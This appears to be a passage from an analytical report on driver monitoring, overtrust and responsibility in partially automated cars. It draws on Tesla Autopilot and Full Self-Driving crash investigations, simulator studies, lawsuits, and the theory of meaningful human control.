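Both Fords had a camera that monitored the driver, but the NTSB found that a brief look at the road reset Ford's timer for distraction warnings. The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away, with only short looks ahead in between. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. Gershon calls such brief glances and touches "check behaviors" because, like a tug on the wheel, they satisfy the monitor without restoring attention.

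The obvious improvement is to add up glances away from the road over a longer period, which NTSB recommends considering. Two simulator studies in Munich tested such a system. It warned drivers who looked away for five seconds straight or for a total of ten seconds out of thirty. To clear the second kind of warning, they had to look back for two full seconds. Forty-five people drove the same city route home from work five times over about a week and a half. The share of time they spent looking away stayed at around 20% from the first drive to the last, so the camera seems to have prevented the gradual decline in attention that IIHS saw in its Volvos.

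On the last drive, the car failed to react to a construction barrier in its lane and gave no warning. An attentive driver had almost six seconds to respond. Three of the 45 drivers hit the barrier, and another ten or so came within a second and a half of it.

For 22 of the drivers, the car had made no mistakes before the barrier. For the other 23, it had announced five times on each drive that it couldn't go on and had handed back control. This second group trusted the car less and reacted faster at the barrier. Over five drives, the reminders of the car's limits helped more than they hurt, even though so many warnings might have taught the drivers to wait for one. The researchers ran the two groups months apart, and most participants were young men, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. It still agrees with the calculation that a driver has more reason to watch a car that regularly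 needs her to take over.

Cameras allow hands-free driving, but drivers take over slightly more slowly when their hands are off the wheel. In recordings of Super Cruise on real roads, drivers had both hands off the wheel more than 75% of the time. When the system handed back control, they took over in 2.4 seconds with both hands off and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 22 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

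### Lockouts

A lockout is the only safeguard that takes away something the driver wants. Lockouts were rare in the month-long Autopilot study. Ten of the 14 drivers never triggered one, because they had learned to answer the first reminder. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip didn't change that person's habits. In the 2022 survey, about 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, though IIHS cautions that some of them had confused a lockout with a temporary pause.

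Stricter safeguards may annoy customers less than carmakers might fear. Most owners in the survey found attention reminders helpful, and once someone had explained the purpose of lockouts, most said these would make them feel safer. A slim majority of those who had been locked out found it irritating, as one would expect of an effective penalty. However, a lockout can penalise only what its sensor detects. If it relies on a torque sensor, drivers are penalised for holding the wheel too lightly but not for reading with one hand on it.

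### Steering together

Reminders and lockouts try to make the driver attend to a task that the car has taken from her, while shared steering leaves her some of the task. In an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, those with and without shared steering were about equally likely to say they would keep a hand on the wheel on an empty road. When the car was passing a trailer that was steady but too close to the line, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would stay hands-off, and the gap was wider still when the trailer weaved. This pattern suggests that these owners would take hold of the wheel when there was a reason to, and not simply because they liked holding it.

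They were also 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the empty road, where they had no reason to, and 26% to 29% more likely to say they would do so beside the trailer. But drivers who like to choose their own lane position may have bought cars that let them.

Shared steering has a better rationale than most safeguards. The drivers on the Swedish test track failed because they thought the car was in charge, and a driver who makes small corrections throughout a journey has less reason to think so. The researchers there proposed something similar, an assistance system that clearly needs an active driver. However, the only evidence so far is what owners say they would do. Ford's BlueCruise allows shared steering, but the cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia recorded no steering by either driver before impact.

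## Tesla Autopilot: what drivers were told and what happened

Tesla began switching on Autopilot in its customers' cars in October 2015. Tesla's software could at first keep a car in its lane on the motorway and can now drive whole routes through cities, but in private owners' cars it is still a Level 2 system. Few other systems have such a long public record of promises, warnings, crash investigations and lawsuits. We can use that record to examine whether the driver in each crash trusted the car too much or something else went wrong.

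### Names, promises and instructions

Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, which Tesla calls Autosteer. From 2016 the company also sold a more expensive option called Full Self-Driving (FSD). At first, buyers were mostly paying for software that Tesla promised to deliver later. A test version for city streets, FSD Beta, reached a few owners in 2020, and in 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name. In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, Condon (2026) recalls that car experts and regulators had called the earlier name misleading.

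The names and some of the company's public statements suggested a car that drives itself. The instructions described a car that needs constant watching.

| Period | Names and public statements | Instructions to drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | The name "Autopilot" | Keep your hands on the wheel at all times, and use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads |
| Late 2016 | A promotional video stating that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons | As before |
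| 2018 | "Full Self-Driving" on sale as an option | An on-screen notice that Autosteer does not make the car autonomous |
| 2026 | Executives' claims that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers | Stay fully attentive, with hands on the wheel |

The 2016 video didn't show a product anyone could buy. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's self-driving work, testified in 2022 that engineers had mapped the route beforehand and wanted to show what they might be able to build. Tesla staff could be just as misleading. Banks and colleagues mention that a service representative told the researcher Mica Endsley that the automated systems were 100% reliable.

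Tesla did warn drivers about Autopilot's limitations. The manual for the 2017 Model X contained more than 50 warnings about them. Before first using Autosteer, an owner had to accept an on-screen notice. According to the notice, Tesla called the feature "Beta" to make drivers more vigilant. Each time Autopilot came on, the car also displayed a reminder to hold the wheel and be ready to take over.

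Tesla has defended the name "Autopilot" by pointing out that aircraft pilots remain in charge when the autopilot is on. Christopher Hart, a board member of the NTSB, responded in a statement attached to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). He wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role, but ordinary drivers may conclude from the name that they don't need to pay attention. He added that very few owners read the manual.

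Survey evidence supports Hart's point about the name. In 2019 IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on what they would consider safe to do while using five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot". No more than a third thought so for any of the other four, including Super Cruise, which, unlike Autopilot, was a hands-free system.

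Most of the survey respondents had never driven a Tesla, so their answers show what the name "Autopilot" suggests to newcomers. Owners learn more about the system. Most of the Autopilot users interviewed in 2022 knew that it didn't make driving autonomous, but some of them still looked away from the road. The name may therefore explain new buyers' expectations better than it explains how experienced owners behave.

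### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A, near Williston. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind him. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his side of the road. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed him.

Autopilot was on but didn't slow the car, the collision warning gave no alert, and the emergency braking didn't activate. None of these systems had malfunctioned. Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, and they couldn't reliably recognise one crossing the road. Other carmakers' emergency brakes at the time had the same limitation.

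The driver did nothing to avoid the lorry either. His last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The car travelled about 2.3 miles in that time. NTSB investigators concluded that he could have seen the lorry early enough to act, but they did not establish why he wasn't watching. They found no sign of tiredness, alcohol or drugs, and no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, though damage to two of the devices left this uncertain.

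The log of the whole trip shows that Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes. In that time, the sensor detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. He may have held it for longer, because a torque sensor can miss a light grip. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel. Six were followed by a first chime, and none by the second, louder one. He responded to every warning in time to keep using Autopilot. Later studies found the same routine in drivers who had learned to satisfy the reminders without watching the road.

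He was also using Autopilot on a road for which Tesla hadn't intended it. Highway 27A has two lanes in each direction and a central reservation, but side roads join it directly, so a lorry was able to turn across it. The car's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed 90 mph. Even a driver who had read the manual might have been unsure whether to use Autopilot on this highway, since the manual described it as suitable for "highways".

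The NTSB found that the probable causes were the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

The car safety regulator, NHTSA, judged the car more favourably, closing an investigation covering 43,781 Teslas without finding a defect. NHTSA mainly checked whether the technology worked as designed, while the NTSB also considered whether the design suited its users. Banks and colleagues criticise the first approach because investigators who examine each part separately and find it sound tend to blame the remaining part, the driver.

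Tesla changed the warnings that September. Before the crash, a driver going faster than 45 mph got the first message after one to five minutes without a detected hand on the wheel. The new software shortened this to two minutes, or three when following another vehicle. A driver who triggered three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. At lower speeds on preferred roads, the first message still came only after ten minutes. A United Nations regulation then about to take effect in Europe required a message after 15 seconds.

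The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop their Level 2 systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way of monitoring drivers' attention than through the steering wheel. Tesla had done neither when the next fatal crashes happened. One of them, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, was much like the first. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes how another Tesla hit a lorry's trailer at a junction, killing one person.

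### Mountain View, California, 2018

The driver in Williston may not have known that his car couldn't detect crossing traffic, but the driver who died in Mountain View on 23 March 2018 knew about the fault that killed him, because he had corrected for it before at the same place.

The driver was a 38-year-old software engineer on his way to work in a Tesla Model X. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the collision. The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph on US Highway 101, approaching an exit lane that splits off to the left. Between the two lanes, a widening triangle of paved road leads to a concrete barrier. The line on the triangle's left side was clear, but the line on its right side had faded.

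- 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned the wheel slightly to the left and the car began to enter the triangle.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was fully inside it. Since there was no longer a vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards the 75 mph that the driver had set.
- The car hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h). It had given no collision warning, and the driver had neither braked nor steered.

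Four days earlier he had written to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's log supports his account. On two earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had turned left in what appears to be the same area, and both times he steered back within two seconds. Tesla had serviced the car between those dates, so after the second error he can hardly have believed that the service had fixed the problem.

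This makes it hard to attribute his death to a false belief about the car, since he had better information about this stretch of road than any manual could have given him. But on the morning of the crash, a strategy game was open on his phone, which was transmitting data at a rate typical of online play. According to its logs, the game was also active during his commute on each of the four previous days. His wife told investigators that he never played while driving. The NTSB thought the game had most likely distracted him, though investigators couldn't tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone.

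He may have known that the car failed at this junction without thinking of it as he approached. A driver supervising the car has to notice where she is, and someone absorbed in a game can miss a place she passes every day. His successful corrections may even have encouraged him to think he could always catch the error in time. He was also less detached than the Williston driver. The sensor detected force on the wheel for about two thirds of the time that Autopilot was on, so judged by hand contact alone, he would have seemed fairly attentive.

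The NTSB also concluded that the Tesla driver most likely would have survived if a safety device at the end of the barrier had been working. The device was meant to crumple and absorb much of the impact, but a Toyota Prius had crushed it eleven days before. The Prius was going faster than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The police hadn't reported the damage, and the state's road department hadn't replaced the device.

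The NTSB listed Autopilot's steering error first among the probable causes, followed by the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It said the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver also contributed. It classified Tesla's response to its two earlier requests as unacceptable and called NHTSA's oversight "misguided" because the regulator waited for problems to appear instead of preventing them. Tesla later updated its lane detection and made the warnings come earlier. In 2024, Tesla settled the family's lawsuit.

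### The 2023 recall and the query that followed

NHTSA began a broader investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It upgraded the investigation in 2022, as EA22002, and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 in detail. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In more than half of the crashes with enough data to tell, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

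This time NHTSA attributed much of the problem to Autopilot's design. It concluded that Autopilot had weak checks on the driver and unusually few limits on its use compared with other makers' Level 2 systems, which created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency also thought that the name could lead people to expect too much.

These numbers can't show how dangerous Autopilot was, because NHTSA selected crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on and had no comparable sample of Teslas driven by hand. But the finding about visible hazards doesn't depend on a crash rate. If a driver has five seconds to see a parked fire engine and does nothing, supervision has failed, however rarely that happens.

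Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It disputed the agency's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to update the cars' software. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash. The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This weakens any safeguard against overtrust, since the drivers most likely to turn it off are the ones who think they don't need it.

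### A jury, a regulator and the end of a name

Tesla won or settled the early lawsuits over Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found it partly liable for a death in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, a driver was reaching for his dropped phone when his Model S went through a junction at the end of a road and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

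Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. It said it would appeal, and the trial judge later refused to set the verdict aside. The driver had testified that he trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Unlike the men in Williston and Mountain View, he was controlling the speed himself and relying on the car as a backup.

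Automatic emergency braking encourages this expectation, which is reasonable up to a point. But the driver also has to supervise the car's steering, and the road goes unwatched if the driver relies on the car to monitor it while the car is designed to rely on the driver.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days if it did not comply in time. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. Adaptive cruise control remained standard, but buyers who also wanted the car to steer had to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In February, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its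 licence.

Tesla has dropped the Autopilot name for new cars in North America, but owners of older cars still have the system. It is doubtful that the change will make drivers more careful, because Tesla removed the simpler product along with the misleading name. New buyers must now either steer for themselves or supervise a car that attempts nearly all of the driving.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

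NHTSA has two large investigations into the newer system. It opened the first, which covers about 2.9 million cars, in October 2025 after reports that Teslas had run red lights and broken other traffic laws with the software on. Condon counts 58 incidents, which led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that the software had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws".

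The second investigation concerns fog and other conditions in which the cameras see poorly. NHTSA opened it in 2024 after crashes in which the system hadn't warned drivers to take over. It now covers 3.2 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall.

A supervising driver can see fog and decide not to use the system, but she gets no such warning before the car starts to cross a red light, so she has to be watching when it does.

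In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transport secretary about drivers sleeping in moving Teslas, citing an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show this, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to defeat it. He requested a written answer by 30 September (凤凰网, *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止*, 2026).

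Forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping is, because people film and share what is shocking, some clips may be staged, and a passing motorist can't tell which system is on. But closed eyes should be easier for a cabin camera to detect than a wandering mind, so if even a few of these drivers were really asleep for long, either the camera failed or someone had bypassed it.

Tesla didn't immediately answer Shepardson's request for comment, but it has said that both systems require a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Many owners said their cars let them take their hands off the wheel for long periods, which conflicts with that requirement. Drivers learn the rules from what the car permits as well as from the manual.

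### Katy, Texas, 2026

At about eight in the evening on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove along a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where the speed limit is 30 mph. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that, according to the sheriff's office, the 44-year-old driver said the car's automated system had been on. Tesla's Elluswamy wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph, and was still pressing it after the crash. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added that Full Self-Driving drives slowly through neighbourhood streets.

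Investigators confirmed Tesla's main point three weeks later. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then manually overrode it by pressing the pedal to 100%. The crash therefore does not prove that the software went out of control.

But the driver's statement may also have been true. In the earlier Teslas that the NTSB examined, a driver could press the accelerator to exceed the set speed without switching the system off, and the automation slowed the car again when the driver released the pedal. If the 2025 car works similarly, the software could have been on, as he said, while his foot determined the speed, as Tesla said. The preliminary findings don't establish whether the system was still steering, so the headline on Condon's article, which describes a human steering the car,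 goes further than the NTSB did.

Driving consists of several functions, and in Katy two parties may have been performing different ones at the same time. "Was the car driving?" is therefore a poor question to put to a driver, a company or a jury. It would be more useful to ask who was controlling the speed, who was steering, what the dashboard displayed, and what the driver believed.

The data can be used to answer the first three questions, but not why he pressed the pedal. He may have meant to brake and hit the accelerator by mistake, in which case the car's surge would have made him press harder. He may also have been ill, or have done it on purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a police report that he wasn't drunk and was cooperating. A driver whose feet have been idle for a while may be more prone to hitting the wrong pedal, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

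The legal cases began before investigators had determined a probable cause. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that the victim's family has sued both the driver and Tesla. The Key Largo verdict suggests that a claim against Tesla can succeed even if the driver was pressing the accelerator, though the driver in that case said he had dropped his phone and expected the car to brake.

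The Katy crash is weak evidence about whether the driver trusted the car too much or supervised it properly. It does show how easily people fit a crash into a story they already believe. Within days, some had blamed the software and others the driver, all relying on one man's account or one company's reading of its own data.

### How safe Tesla says the system is

Tesla is right that individual crashes don't show whether its software makes driving more or less dangerous, and this is its best defence. In about ten years, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. But Americans drive Teslas a very large number of miles. If the same drivers would have crashed more often without the software, it has prevented deaths that crash investigations can't count.

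Musk and other Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* summarises a 2026 Reuters investigation that found two faults in the comparison. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off for cars with the software, but all crashes, including minor bumps, for the whole country. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks recent safety equipment.

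The first fault alone can account for the whole apparent difference in safety. As a made-up example, suppose two equally safe groups of cars each have 50 crashes per 100 million miles, 5 of them severe enough to set off an airbag. Counting only the 5 airbag crashes for the first group but all 50 crashes for the second makes the first group look ten times safer.

Tesla has also published crash rates for its own cars when people drive them by hand. This comparison is fairer because the cars are of similar age and the company can count crashes in the same way. But drivers still choose where to use the software. If they use it mostly on easy stretches and take over at difficult junctions, the hand-driven miles will include more of the dangerous situations.

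Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its supervisor together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hand-driven cars have 5 airbag crashes per 100 million miles. The software would have 100 if nobody watched it, but attentive drivers prevent 96 of them. The supervised cars have 4, so the company can truthfully advertise 20% fewer crashes. But a driver who hears this and stops watching raises her risk from 4 crashes per 100 million miles to 100. A statistic about supervised driving gives her no reason to supervise less, even if "ten times safer than a human" sounds like a reason to.

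Such claims have also reached regulators and lawmakers. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2026 and is seeking approval across the European Union. Carscoops reports that a Tesla manager then told Swedish regulators that the software could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures came from American data and assumed that Teslas using the software replaced all other vehicles. The Swedish agency replied that it would examine the basis for the figures. U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever requested the crash data behind the claims.

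Banks and colleagues cite a calculation that a car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers do. Tesla's customers have driven far more than that, billions of miles, with its software on, but outsiders lack access to the data needed to make the comparison. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes together with the miles driven using such systems. By 2020 the NTSB had judged NHTSA's response unacceptable.

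### How much trust explains

Investigators infer overreliance from behaviour. Nobody asked the driver in Williston how far he trusted his car, and the 25 seconds of hand contact it detected in 37 minutes could have several explanations. He may have believed that Autopilot would see a lorry. He may have stopped thinking about whether it would, which is trust in Nguyen's sense. Or he may have known the risk and accepted it. His driving record might suggest this, since he had received eight speeding tickets in about five years, the last for driving at 64 mph in a 35 mph zone. A clearer manual could have corrected only a mistaken belief about what Autopilot would see.

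One way to weigh trust against the other causes is to ask what would have changed the outcome.

| Change | Williston | Mountain View | Katy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver watches the road | Enough time to brake | Almost six seconds to steer back | Unclear without knowing why he pressed the pedal |
| The system refuses to run outside its operating limits | Autopilot stays off on this road | Little difference on a motorway | Little difference, since the software drives on city streets |
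| Automatic braking recognises the obstacle | Could prevent the crash or soften it | Could prevent the crash or soften it | Unclear with the accelerator fully down |
| Someone else does their job | The lorry driver gives way | The road department repairs the barrier | No known example |

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the first two crashes, so the NTSB reasonably listed inattention among the causes. But other changes could have prevented them too, and most would have been easier to achieve than getting every owner to pay constant attention. For example, Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable on roads with cross traffic through a single update, and California could have replaced a crushed barrier.

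The table also shows why no single remedy follows from the case. Enforced operating limits might have saved the man in Williston, but they would not have helped the man in Mountain View, who was on a suitable road. He had accepted the car's warnings and knew it made mistakes at that location, so more information about Autopilot would not have helped him either. He needed a car that could detect that he was no longer looking at the road, but Tesla was still using the steering wheel to monitor drivers' attention.

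## Responsibility: who answers for the driving

A jury in Miami divided the blame for one Tesla crash between the driver and the company. Prosecutors in Texas charged another driver before investigators had established a cause. People argue about "responsibility" in such cases without distinguishing three things they may mean by it. Responsibility for a task is a duty someone has before anything goes wrong, such as watching the road. Liability for harm means having to pay for the damage or face punishment afterwards. Control is the ability to change what happens.

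In *Automation*, a set of lecture slides, the American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith further divides responsibility into technical, legal and moral kinds. Within legal responsibility, he separates obligations from fines, civil liability and criminal liability. These distinctions rarely matter in ordinary driving, because one person usually has the task, the control and the liability, but automation can split these among different people.

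### One crash at three levels

Imagine a car travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h at dusk. A van has broken down in its lane, and the van's driver is standing behind it. The automated system doesn't recognise the van, so the car hits it without slowing down and badly injures him.

The woman driving at Level 2 was reading a message when her task was to watch for the van, and she could have braked if she had looked up in time. The maker also had some control, since its engineers decided what the software would recognise and whether a camera would detect that she was reading. A court could make her pay all the damages or divide them between driver and maker, as the Miami jury did.

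At Level 3, she was reading a book, which the maker allowed, and the car never asked her to take over, so watching for the van wasn't her task. She still had the same brake pedal in front of her, which gave her the physical means to prevent the crash but no duty to use it. If the car had asked her to take over ten seconds earlier and she had kept reading, she would have neglected her own task.

At Level 4, she was a passenger in a taxi without pedals, and the company that runs the taxi had the driving task and control of the car. An insurer may still be the first to pay the injured man, though it had no part in the driving.

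### Meaningful human control

If the person in the car isn't steering, and at Levels 3 and 4 isn't even watching, it is unclear in what sense anyone controls the car. One answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force. Many of them accepted the phrase without a detailed theory of its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and suggested that it also applies to cars. Their theory, adapted from a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their own actions, sets two conditions for such control.

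One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that gets good results can still fail this condition by responding to the wrong thing. In their example, a program distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that keeps its lane by following the vehicle ahead does what its driver wants until that vehicle drifts onto the hard shoulder.

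The relevant people need not include the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should follow society's traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's peculiar reading of them. A car can therefore satisfy the tracking condition by keeping to the speed limit even when its owner is late for work. Engineers can also help to satisfy the condition by changing the road. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane may keep it under meaningful control without changing the software.

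The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame her for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when she crashes, but she could have decided not to drink, so her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to him instead.

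One person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody satisfies the condition. The same could happen with a Level 2 car if its engineers know that it often misses stationary vehicles but regard the driver as responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but believes the car will brake.

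On this theory, putting a person at the controls doesn't guarantee meaningful human control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on doesn't have it, but a driverless taxi could be under such control if its company understood the vehicle and answered for it. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, therefore treat drivers, policymakers and traffic regulations as parts of the system along with the car. They add that a controller needs practical skill as well as knowledge, and that designers should match the system to what its users can do.

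Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is plainly guilty, but on this theory still has the weapon under control. The theory is meant to ensure that someone can be blamed for the harm and that someone has the ability and motive to prevent it.

### Tracking and tracing in Tesla owners' accounts

The theory does not say how to establish whether a real car satisfies the two conditions. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, tried to test tracking with 99 of the 103 interviews with Tesla users from 2022. A program searched the transcripts for words about accelerating, braking or lanes near words about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it. Their total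 counts across all the driving tasks are as follows.

| What the driver expressed | The car did what the driver wanted | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car was doing what they wanted. This is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used the same few sentences to judge both whether a driver felt unsafe and whether the car was doing what she wanted. A driver explaining why she felt unsafe will nearly always mention something the car did wrong.

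In 13 passages, drivers felt safe although the car had not done what they wanted. One driver felt very safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator to override any sudden braking. Another braked when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Their sense of safety came from their own readiness to correct the car, so anyone who surveyed owners only on whether they felt safe would have wrongly attributed that feeling to the car's driving.

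The study also considered only the drivers' reasons. A car that did whatever its driver wanted, even tailgating, would score perfectly on this test. But it would fail the original condition, which also covers the reasons of lawmakers and other road users.

In a second study of the same interviews, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) added the maker's expectations and tested tracing as well as tracking. For tracking, they compared drivers' accounts of four safety features with Tesla's descriptions. In more than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, the feature worked as Tesla described and the driver was content. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. They prevented some crashes that drivers had not seen coming, but they also missed debris on the road and reacted to obstacles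 that weren't there. Sometimes a feature worked as described and still alarmed the driver, for example by keeping the car in its lane but very close to a row of parked vehicles.

To assess tracing, the researchers asked whether drivers knew they had to stay alert with both hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers did accept responsibility. One said that blaming Autopilot would mean losing in court, and another said that a wreck would be the driver's own fault, not Tesla's. Their behavior was less consistent. Thirty-nine people mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, and many were less ready to step in with Autopilot than with FSD Beta. Suryana and colleagues concluded that the two systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control, and that making drivers morally responsible isn't enough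 to keep them watching.

That conclusion is sound, but the test was narrower than the theory. The researchers chose the driver as the person to whom the car's actions should trace back because Tesla assigns her that role. Under the theory, an engineer or manager who understood the system and answered for it would also qualify. The researchers also derived their criteria from Tesla's instructions, but a driver can keep both hands on the wheel as instructed without knowing that the car can miss a stationary van. The interviewed drivers clearly knew that others would hold them to account, which is half of what tracing requires. The other half is understanding what the system can do, and the study provides much less evidence about whether they did.

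### The driver, the company or nobody

Tesla holds that the supervising driver answers for the car because she agreed to watch it. She accepted a notice saying so, she could have driven by hand, and she enjoys the convenience. By this reasoning, a driver who picked up her phone a minute before the crash is responsible even if she couldn't react at the last moment, because, like a drunk driver, she chose to put herself in that state. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* mentions a related argument, that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it.

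That argument applies at least as well to the company, which chose to sell the system. The driver's agreement is also weaker than it sounds, and the man behind the van never agreed to anything. She gave hers by touching a screen, probably without knowing how hard the task would be. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites researchers who question whether such drivers have given informed consent at all.

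The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers what driving is like for the person in the car. He starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that people are responsible for what they do only if they control it and know what they are doing. He adds that responsibility is always owed to someone, so a driver can act responsibly only if she notices the people she might hurt and sees them as people. This is already difficult in ordinary traffic, where metal and glass hide other drivers. In a car that drives itself, she becomes a passenger and has little reason to engage with the road. If the car is only partly automated, he expects her to lose some skill and attention, and with them some of her ability to see what matters morally.

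This explains why reminding drivers that they are responsible does so little good. The reminder assigns them a duty without restoring the engagement they need to fulfill it. But Coeckelbergh's argument is based on reflection rather than measurement, and some of the Tesla owners reported noticing more of the traffic, not less, once they no longer had to steer. A loss of engagement also doesn't always excuse the driver, since someone who opens a game on her phone has disengaged on purpose. His argument is most persuasive when attention fades without any such decision, and in those cases it shifts part of the responsibility to the people who designed the driver's role.

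Walker Smith avoids the problem by arguing that companies, rather than individuals or computers, will drive automated vehicles. A company is a legal subject that acts through its employees and machines, and it can still do the right thing after its technology fails. He wants the company to explain why it considers its cars reasonably safe and to promise the public that it will market only what it reasonably believes to be safe, be candid about limitations and failures, and put things right when it fails. Keeping this promise includes managing public expectations and supervising the product for as long as it is in use.

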